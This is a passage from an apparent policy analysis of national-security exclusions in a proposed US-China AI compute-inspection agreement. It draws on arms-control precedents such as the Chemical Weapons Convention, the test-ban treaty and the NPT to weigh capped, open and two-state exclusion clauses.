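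Challenge inspections are harder to fit into American law. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant based on probable cause if the owner of a challenged site refuses consent. Under a similar rule for AI, an American judge might have to decide whether China's evidence against an American company amounted to probable cause, and China might not want to reveal how it got that evidence. The practical solution is to get companies' consent in advance. Only a few companies own clusters large enough for the biggest runs, and the government could require them to accept inspections as a condition of its contracts with them.

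The same 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such right. American negotiators could therefore accept strict rules on AI inspections, and Congress could restore the exclusion afterwards. China would have good reason to ask to see the implementing law before it opened its own sites.

Companies would also want compensation if inspectors leaked their methods. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation for disclosing them. But money would be a poor remedy if a company's weights reached a competitor, so its lawyers would probably care more about preventing inspectors from ever obtaining the weights, as the proposed network taps are meant to do.

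### What Beijing would need

China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Government bodies decide what is secret, and the secrecy administration settles disputes. Officials could therefore classify the size of a commercial training run without claiming a military purpose. In an inspection agreement, this power would work much like a self-judged exclusion.

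The law also lets organisations share secrets with foreigners if the competent authorities approve and the recipients sign a confidentiality agreement. China has relaxed a related barrier before. For years it kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on the ground that audit papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove the companies from American stock exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined audit papers in Hong Kong that autumn. By December the American regulator reported that it had received complete access.

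That case suggests that China can relax its secrecy rules when its leadership sees enough to gain. It also involved something like an exclusion, because two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They gave other reasons, but their departure took some of the most sensitive companies out of the regulator's future reach. A state couldn't as easily remove its military data centres from an AI agreement that covered every large cluster.

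Authority over AI in China is spread across many bodies. Asia Society's list includes the internet regulator, the planning agency, the People's Liberation Army, and the industry, science, foreign, security and police ministries. None is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced models. A foreign ministry negotiator could promise access to a data centre that the security ministry or the army then refused to provide. Washington would probably need China's top leaders to visibly back any promise about military sites. It would also probably need one Chinese office with the power to carry out that promise.

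Inspectors could also expose weakness. Khrushchev worried that inspections would show how little the Soviet Union had, and China may have the same concern about its computing. Bessent said in November that Chinese chip makers were probably many years behind. An accurate count of China's chips could prove him right, and an enemy could use the figures to judge how long Chinese AI services would last in a war.

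A chip count could hurt Beijing even if it showed that China had many chips, because inspectors who recorded serial numbers might discover some that were smuggled in despite American export controls. Washington could then use the records to find and close the supply route. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened those controls again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent chips. Beijing would probably demand a promise that Washington would not use inspection records to enforce export controls. Starting a new record of the chips already in China, without asking where they came from, would meet both sides' needs better than excluding those chips from inspection.

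### China and inspections under the test ban

China's most relevant experience comes from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty negotiations, which ended in 1996. Unlike China's agreements with the IAEA, this treaty would allow international inspectors to search places that China had not offered for inspection. Beijing accepted the principle but tried to limit who could start a search and what evidence could justify it.

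The treaty provides for a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. The United States wanted to let states use their own intelligence, such as satellite images, when they requested an inspection. China objected that this would favour countries with advanced intelligence services and invite abuse. China wanted requests to rest on the international network, and proposed adding satellites to it so that every member could see the same evidence. The final text leaves out the satellites and allows national intelligence if it is collected in line with international law.

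The two countries also disagreed about how many votes an inspection should need. Under the test ban, a 51-member Executive Council decides whether an inspection goes ahead. The chairman's draft required a simple majority, or 26 votes, and China wanted two thirds, or 34. They settled on 30. China did not reject challenge inspections in general, since in 1993 it had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council votes only on whether to stop an inspection. Its nuclear test site and weapons laboratories were probably more sensitive than anything chemical inspectors would see.

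The treaty also limits how much area a state may restrict. An inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. Within that area, the inspected state may declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5% of the largest permitted inspection area. The state must still try to answer the inspectors' questions about those sites by other means.

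Both governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Their signatures are the best evidence that they can agree to a limited exclusion from inspection at sites connected with their most important weapons. This evidence is limited because neither has ratified the treaty and it has never entered into force, so both have received diplomatic credit for accepting inspections without having to admit an inspector under it.

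For AI, China would probably again oppose inspections that began with an American intelligence report. China would be better suited by a schedule of random visits, or by automatic requests when monitoring equipment found a discrepancy. The United States would lose some freedom to act on its own intelligence, but it would not have to reveal a source each time it asked to inspect a building.

### How a leader and a follower value the same exclusion

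An equal allowance of hidden chips would favor the state with better algorithms. Suppose each state may keep 10,000 chips hidden from inspectors, which gives both the same number of hidden FLOP. If the leader's algorithms are a year ahead, and the FLOP needed for a given result fall to a third every year, the follower would need 30,000 chips to do what the leader can do with 10,000. The leader can also run a better finished model on its hidden chips.

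The leader would mainly fear that the follower will use its closed halls to catch up in secret. If the leader's best declared model took 10^27 FLOP, the follower would need almost eight years to match that amount on 10,000 chips, or about 24 years if its algorithms were a year behind. A leader that worried only about this could accept a fairly generous exclusion. The follower would fear that the leader will use its own closed halls to move further ahead. If the leader used a tenth of that computing to improve its best model, the work would take 289 days on 10,000 chips. The follower therefore has more reason to insist on a low cap, at least for training.

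The leader and the follower also have different reasons for wanting an exclusion. The leader has more valuable methods to protect, and an inspector who learned how the leader trained its models could save the follower years of work. The follower may care more about hiding how many chips it has and where they are. Confidential checking would address the leader's concern better than the follower's, because even a perfectly confidential check of a training run shows that the chips for it exist.

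The United States is probably the leader and China the follower, but China may have an advantage in electricity supply or in the speed of building data centres, and a state that expects to overtake its rival will want rules that suit a leader. Each government might also misjudge its position, since the exclusions make it harder to tell who is ahead.

Washington might offer chips in exchange for access, but it would probably gain little by doing so at present. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply.

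### Are exclusions the price of consent?

An invented example shows when the claim holds. Each state gains from seeing its rival's sites and loses from opening its own. The leader gains 6 from access to commercial sites and 3 from access to military sites, but loses 3 and 8 from opening its own. The follower gains 5 and 4 and loses 4 and 10. The table gives the gain minus the loss.

| Arrangement | Leader | Follower |
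|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 0 | 0 |
| All sites open | 9 − 11 = −2 | 9 − 14 = −5 |
| Military sites excluded | 6 − 3 = 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Military sites and half the commercial sites excluded | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| All sites open, after a crisis that doubles the gains | 18 − 11 = 7 | 18 − 14 = 4 |

With these numbers, both states refuse full access but accept inspections once they can exclude military sites. The fourth row shows that wider exclusions can make them refuse again. Closing half the commercial sites as well halves the burden of inspections, but it reduces the gain by much more because a forbidden run could easily take place in the closed half. A government that asks for the largest exclusion it can get may end up with an agreement that neither side wants.

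**No inspections.** The understandings reached in Lima and Shenzhen show that the two governments can agree on AI without any checks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer without waiting for a joint regime. This is sensible for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as preventing its own models from escaping control. It is much less suitable for a ban on secret training runs. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections.

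**Warnings only.** The incident channel is in this category, and IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a fuller version with a coordinating group, technical and industry subgroups, and reviews after each incident. It also proposes adapting existing defence channels, including a telephone link, to military AI. Neither state would have to admit inspectors, so neither would need an exclusion. A warning can limit the damage when both sides want to contain an accident, but a state that has trained a forbidden model will not report it. Each side could also keep quiet about accidents in military systems, which may be the ones its rival most needs to hear about.

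**Wider access after a crisis.** The last row of the table assumes that a crisis makes inspections more valuable without making them more dangerous. An accident with a runaway AI system might do that, since both countries would want to prevent another. A military confrontation would also increase each side's fear of spying. If the dangers doubled along with the gains, both would refuse full access again.

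Crises have a mixed record of getting governments to accept more scrutiny. In the year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link and a partial test ban, but not on inspections. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents within five months, but it left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991 led to wider access for inspectors, but the model Additional Protocol took six years and the United States kept its national-security exclusion.

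The claim is therefore roughly right for on-site inspections under present conditions. Neither government is likely to admit its rival's inspectors to every military data centre, and a crisis would not reliably change that. But the claim does not justify an exclusion without limits or outside review. Both governments have signed the test-ban treaty, which allows narrower exclusions than that, and neither has publicly said how much computing it would need to exclude.

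Waiting for a crisis could also delay inspections. Diplomats can write a warning agreement in a few months, but engineers would need years to test monitoring equipment that both sides trust and install it in large data centres. If that work had not started before the crisis, the two governments might want inspections but be able to offer each other little more than a telephone hotline and tours of the data centres.

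## When exclusions make common inspection rules discriminatory

If the United States and China keep inspectors out of their military data centres, other governments will have to decide whether to join an agreement that exposes them to more thorough inspection than the two leading powers face. Drafters could avoid naming any country by letting every state exclude its military computing, but only states with large military clusters would gain much from this.

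### Equal wording and unequal effect

Suppose three states join the reference agreement with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and each may exclude its military sites. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier examples, the exclusion leaves these gaps:

| State | All AI chips | Chips at military sites | Forbidden runs a year that inspectors can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
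| Large | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 252 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Small | 20,000 | None | None |

Both states have made the same promise. Inspectors can check all of the small state's chips, which could complete 25 forbidden runs a year, but they cannot rule out 252 runs by the large state.

A common inspection rule becomes discriminatory when two states could both break it but inspectors can check only one of them. A rule can affect states differently without being unfair. Inspectors can reasonably spend most of their time in the countries with the most chips, and a state with no large clusters gives up very little by accepting inspections.

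A small state may also have military secrets, but an exclusion for military sites does not protect them if the armed forces rent chips from a commercial cloud at home. If the armed forces rent chips abroad, only the host country can invoke the exclusion. A government that can't afford a separate military cluster therefore gets the least protection for its military work.

Lower thresholds would make this worse. A state with 5,000 chips cannot complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, but it could complete six runs of 10^25. If better algorithms forced negotiators to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would start visiting that state while the large state's military sites stayed closed.

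Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had a similar dispute. By November 2006 they had declared 5,225 general chemical plants, more than five times as many as the declared plants making chemicals on the convention's lists. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* recommended more inspections of the general plants because 10% to 15% of them had flexible equipment that might be able to make weapons agents. But general chemical plants exist throughout the developing world, where plants making listed chemicals are rare. Pakistan had already objected in 2003 to any shift of attention away from higher-risk chemicals.

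### Complaints about the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal in its wording as well as its effect, and India has refused to join it for that reason. India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off date. It could therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, by giving up its weapons and opening all its nuclear material to inspection. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became India's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

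India's complaint is about the two legal classes, so better inspection methods would not resolve it. India does accept inspections under common rules. It was among the first 130 countries to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, which an introductory text to India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* describes as "universal, multilateral and non-discriminatory".

States inside the nuclear treaty have complained that the demands on them keep growing. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that by 2005 only states that had signed an Additional Protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. The G8 group of industrial countries also wanted the protocol to become an essential standard for nuclear trade, according to Hirsch. The United States, whose own protocol did not take effect until 2009, was asking importers to accept more inspection than it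 would accept itself.

Brazil objected to such conditions at the treaty's 2026 review conference. It argued that a state's rights under the treaty cannot depend on accepting a voluntary protocol, because the treaty requires only the standard safeguards agreement. Brazil has a good legal argument, but it also has an interest in making it, since its position spares it extra visits while it develops a nuclear submarine.

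At a preparatory meeting for the conference, a group of states, probably the non-aligned countries, made a similar point about the IAEA. According to a United Nations summary record, the group warned that the agency would exceed its powers and damage its credibility if it turned voluntary measures into legal obligations.

The group also reaffirmed that exporters should supply non-nuclear-weapon states only after those states accept inspection of all their nuclear material, so it was not asking for looser rules for everyone. In 2008 the main exporting countries had exempted India, which is outside the treaty, from a similar requirement. This gave India many of the benefits of membership without the full inspections that members had accepted.

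The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including, so unequal inspections were apparently not the immediate cause. The article also criticises the five nuclear-armed states for intransigence.

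The treaty still has about 190 members after more than half a century of such complaints. Resentment has led states to resist stricter inspections more than it has driven them out.

### The American exemptions from the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no state the right to keep chemical weapons. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had to declare and destroy them under inspection, as India and South Korea did. A state facing a challenge inspection may limit inspectors' access but has no right to refuse the inspection.

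The United States then exempted itself from parts of these common rules. In April 1997 the Senate required the president to certify that no chemical sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Congress made this a legal ban in the implementing law of October 1998. The same law lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a further provision sharply limited how many American chemical plants had to submit declarations and accept routine inspections.

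Under the U.S. Code, the president can refuse both routine and challenge inspections, at private plants as well as military bases. The president does not have to show that harm is likely or give inspectors any other evidence. The only stated limit is that a refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) explains that the provisions on refusals and samples were meant to protect national security and confidential business information. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had already agreed that the convention protected their secrets well enough. Tucker writes that the Clinton administration accepted the exemptions in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification,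 so the senators were apparently more worried than the agencies that would have to admit inspectors.

While Congress was still considering exemptions, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, predicted that other countries would "surely exploit these loopholes".

### Which states followed the American example

India came closest to copying the American law. An act its parliament passed in August 2000 lets the government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection contrary to India's national security or economic interests. The act's chapter *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, also bars inspectors from sending samples to any laboratory outside India.

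India can refuse inspections on wider grounds than the United States can, because its grounds include economic interests, but its power to refuse covers fewer places. That power would also be awkward to use against a challenge inspection because the act, read literally, would require the government to treat the suspected building as a chemical weapons plant before it could keep inspectors out.

Pakistan adopted a softer clause less than seven weeks later. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Ordinance, 2000* requires the authority that approves inspections to ensure that nobody abuses the convention "to the detriment of the security and economic interests of Pakistan". The authority must also protect sensitive installations unrelated to the convention, as the convention permits. No court may question the validity of an approval. An official could use the clause on abuse to delay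 or narrow an inspection, but it does not expressly allow a refusal.

The evidence that states copied the United States varies a great deal:

| State | What it did | Evidence of American influence |
|---|---|---|
| India | Enacted a power of refusal and a ban on sending samples abroad | Strong for samples: Tucker writes that India emulated the American condition, and the wording is very similar |
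| Pakistan | Enacted a general duty to protect security and economic interests | None stated |
| Russia | Took first steps towards similar exemptions by 2001 | Tucker reports the steps; the Arms Control Association reports a threat to copy the exemptions |
| China and some American allies | Threatened to copy the exemptions | The Arms Control Association reports the threats without naming the allies |

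The prediction was partly right. At least one large country copied an exemption into law, and several others used the American example as an argument, but the available accounts do not show a general rush to pass similar laws.

### What happened to inspections

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW, so the United States had never used its power to refuse one. That power may have discouraged requests. A government that wanted to inspect an American site could expect a refusal, and Washington would have found it hard to complain if Iran had refused an American request on the same grounds. But the fear of exposing intelligence sources or provoking a challenge in return may have been enough to deter governments anyway.

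Tucker proposed in 2001 that the president promise not to use the power of refusal while in office, since Congress was unlikely to repeal all the exemptions. The United States could then request a challenge inspection without giving the other state an excuse to refuse.

The ban on exporting samples has had a more definite effect. Tucker wrote in 2007 that it had seriously constrained analysis outside the inspected country. If on-site tests are inconclusive, the convention allows inspectors to split a sample and send it to at least two approved laboratories. A finding is much more convincing when laboratories in different countries agree. If all the laboratories must be in the inspected country, other governments have to trust that its officials did not influence the analysis.

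Such analysis proved important in Iraq, where laboratory tests of samples taken by UN inspectors showed that the country had put the nerve agent VX into weapons, which it had long denied. But OPCW inspectors rarely took samples in ordinary inspections of chemical plants, so the ban has probably made little difference to most visits, though it would matter most in a serious dispute.

A similar ban could do more damage to AI inspections. If a law barred all inspection data from leaving the country, the hashes from network taps would have to stay too, and the inspected state could alter them together with its records. An exemption for hashes would prevent this without releasing the records.

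The clearest harm came from an American delay. The United States submitted its declaration of chemical plants in May 2000, three years late, partly because Congress had been slow to pass the implementing law. Until then, inspectors could not make routine visits to American plants, so European companies received a larger share of the inspections. In 1999 the European states refused further inspections until the United States complied. Iran and other countries that were late with their own declarations could point to the American example.

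The Europeans had tolerated American exemptions that had no practical effect, but they objected to doing the work of inspections while their American competitors were spared it. AI inspectors could expect the same reaction if they visited European commercial data centres every month and never entered comparable American ones.

When routine inspections eventually began in the United States, American officials defined plant boundaries narrowly and restricted access. Tucker reports that, as a result, inspectors could not confirm that forbidden chemicals were absent. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but the government was not. The OPCW responded by inspecting the same companies repeatedly.

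Other members also weakened the inspections. They approved rules that let host officials copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks, computers and cameras before the team leaves. The Arms Control Association says governments can also reject individual inspectors, which lets a host keep out anyone who has recorded too many doubts. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a state must exhaust all other consultation before requesting a challenge inspection, although the convention does not require this. Many governments wanted weaker inspections for their own reasons, though the American exemptions did set a bad example.

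### An exclusion for two states or for all

If only the United States and China may exclude military computing, the AI agreement will create two legal classes of states, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Negotiators would need a way to decide which states may use the exclusion. A list of named states would look outdated as soon as another state built comparable clusters. Requiring a minimum amount of military computing would be worse, because a state just below the minimum could qualify by building more.

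If every state may exclude military computing, the agreement treats all states alike, but inspectors may face closed sites in dozens of countries. Suppose 30 states each exclude 10,000 chips. Inspectors would be unable to check 300,000 chips, and each state could use its excluded chips to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. Without a cap on exclusions, governments could also move commercial clusters onto military bases, and the agreement might then cover only the states that chose not to.

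Drafters can reduce the problem by capping the amount of computing each state may exclude from inspection, instead of restricting which states may claim exclusions. Under the cap of about 790 chips described earlier, no state could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year on its excluded chips alone. Allies might still combine their allowances. Thirteen states with 790 chips each would have just over 10,000, enough to finish the run in about four weeks if they could train efficiently over long-distance links. The agreement would therefore also have to limit links between excluded sites in different countries.

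A low common cap avoids creating separate legal classes and keeps the hidden total small. Its main difficulty is political, because the United States and China have the most military computing and so would lose the most from it.

### The case for accepting unequal exposure

The best argument for an unequal agreement is that the alternative may be no agreement. If the large state in the first example refuses to join without its exclusion, inspectors can account for 1.8 million of its two million chips by accepting the exclusion, and none by rejecting it. The small state would have to open its own data centres, but it would learn far more about the large state than it could find out alone. States with no large clusters would get this information while giving up almost nothing.

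Nuclear inspections offer some support for this argument, because President Clinton's promise of partial American participation was enough to end the deadlock over the Additional Protocol.

States also accept other kinds of inequality in international agencies. On the IAEA's Board of Governors, 13 of the 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 go to members elected with attention to regional balance (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The IAEA and the OPCW also help members use nuclear technology and chemistry for peaceful purposes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly attract members by sharing safe applications of AI.

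An exclusion might also shrink over time if armed forces came to allow confidential checking at some military sites after states had tested it at commercial ones. But the American record on nuclear inspections gives little reason to count on this, since Congress made the national-security exclusion from those inspections stricter when it passed the implementing law in 2006.

### The case against it

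The main argument against unequal exposure is that excluded AI sites could hide a violation of the agreement itself, unlike the American sites excluded from nuclear inspections. The states with the largest exclusions would also be the most able to break the rule. Smaller countries would be opening their own sites without learning what mattered most to them, which is whether those states were complying.

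Other countries would have fewer ways than the United States and China to make up for inspections lost to national-security exclusions. The two rivals can watch each other's military sites with satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Countries such as Brazil and Kenya can do far less of this and would have to rely on what the great powers chose to share. They would therefore lose more assurance from an exclusion than the two rivals would.

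Control over chips could increase the inequality. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. This would give governments a strong reason to take part. Many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the main exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

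The condition would apply to importers generally, but it would affect some more than others. The United States gets many of its advanced chips from Taiwan, but it would be hard to cut off because it designs most of them. China is building its own supply. A middle power that needed imported chips could lose them for refusing an inspection that the United States or China could refuse safely. Brazil's objection to making nuclear trade depend on an Additional Protocol would apply here with more force.

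Unequal rules are also harder to improve later. If negotiators want to lower the compute threshold or add checks on finished models, countries that already feel unfairly exposed could refuse until the United States and China open their military sites. States with something to hide could join them and present their refusal as a protest against discrimination.

Unequal exposure to inspection is a reasonable concession for participation if the hidden computing is too small for a forbidden run, but not if the two leading powers can hide as much as they like. In the first example, accounting for 1.8 million chips would be a real achievement, but other states would still have to trust the large state about the 252 runs a year that its hidden chips could support.

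### What other countries want from AI agreements

Middle powers and developing countries have spoken more about their access to AI and their role in decisions than about inspections. A UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that only seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the developing world, took part in none. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution from China, with more than 140 sponsors, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

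A year later the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI and for rules that meet the needs of developing countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, raised a different concern in January 2026, saying that Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant powers and giant cloud companies.

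Before accepting inspectors, these governments would probably ask for seats on the inspecting body, access to chips and help training their own specialists. These benefits might persuade them to join but would not help anyone find a forbidden run.

The United Nations may also be a poor place to challenge military exclusions. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but limited both to non-military matters. Developing countries can use them to ask for a larger role in governing commercial AI, but they would need another forum to discuss who may inspect a military data centre.

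### Five tests for an exclusion clause

Drafters can judge a proposed exclusion by asking who may invoke it, who reviews its use, how much computing above the threshold it removes from inspection, whether the state owes other evidence, and whether the exclusion expires. Here are three invented clauses to compare:

- **Two-state clause:** The United States and China may exclude any site of direct national-security significance.
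- **Open clause:** Any state may refuse an inspection that it determines may threaten its national security.
- **Capped clause:** Any state may exclude sites that its own agencies operate, up to a total of 790 chips. It must give inspectors a chip count and independent power readings for each site. The other members of the agreement's council can reject an exclusion, and each one lapses after two years unless they renew it.

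The third row of the table uses the three states from the first example, with the United States or China as the large one.

| Test | Two-state clause | Open clause | Capped clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | Two named states | Every state | Every state |
| Who reviews it? | Nobody | Nobody | The other council members |
| How much does it remove? | At least 252 runs a year in the large state; none in the others | Potentially every run in all three states | Less than one run a year in each state |
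| Does the state owe other evidence? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it expire? | No | No; a state can refuse each new request | After two years, unless renewed |

The two-state clause resembles the American nuclear exclusion in Article 1.b but also covers China. It fails all five tests, though it leaves the medium and small states fully open to inspection. The large state could also hide more than 252 runs a year by moving chips to excluded sites.

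The open clause, which resembles the American chemical weapons law, passes the test of equal rights but could be the most damaging of the three. The small state had nothing to exclude under a clause limited to military sites, but under the open clause it could refuse every inspection and hide 25 runs a year. The large state could refuse inspections of commercial data centres as well as military ones.

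The capped clause passes all five tests, as long as the review is independent. If the United States and China could each veto the council's decisions, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, either could protect its own exclusion or an ally's. Letting all members except the state concerned decide by a two-thirds majority would prevent that. It would also give smaller countries some influence over exclusions they don't need.

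The expiry date matters because algorithms improve. At the rate assumed earlier, 790 chips could do as much after two years as about 7,100 could at the start. The council would therefore have to reconsider both the cap and the exclusion at each renewal.

A larger allowance could still treat states alike if each one had to provide more evidence for every chip above the basic cap. For example, a state that wanted to keep 10,000 chips at closed sites might have to let inspectors seal all but 790 of them and check the seals every two weeks. Any state could choose this, but those excluding the most computing would have to accept the most checks.
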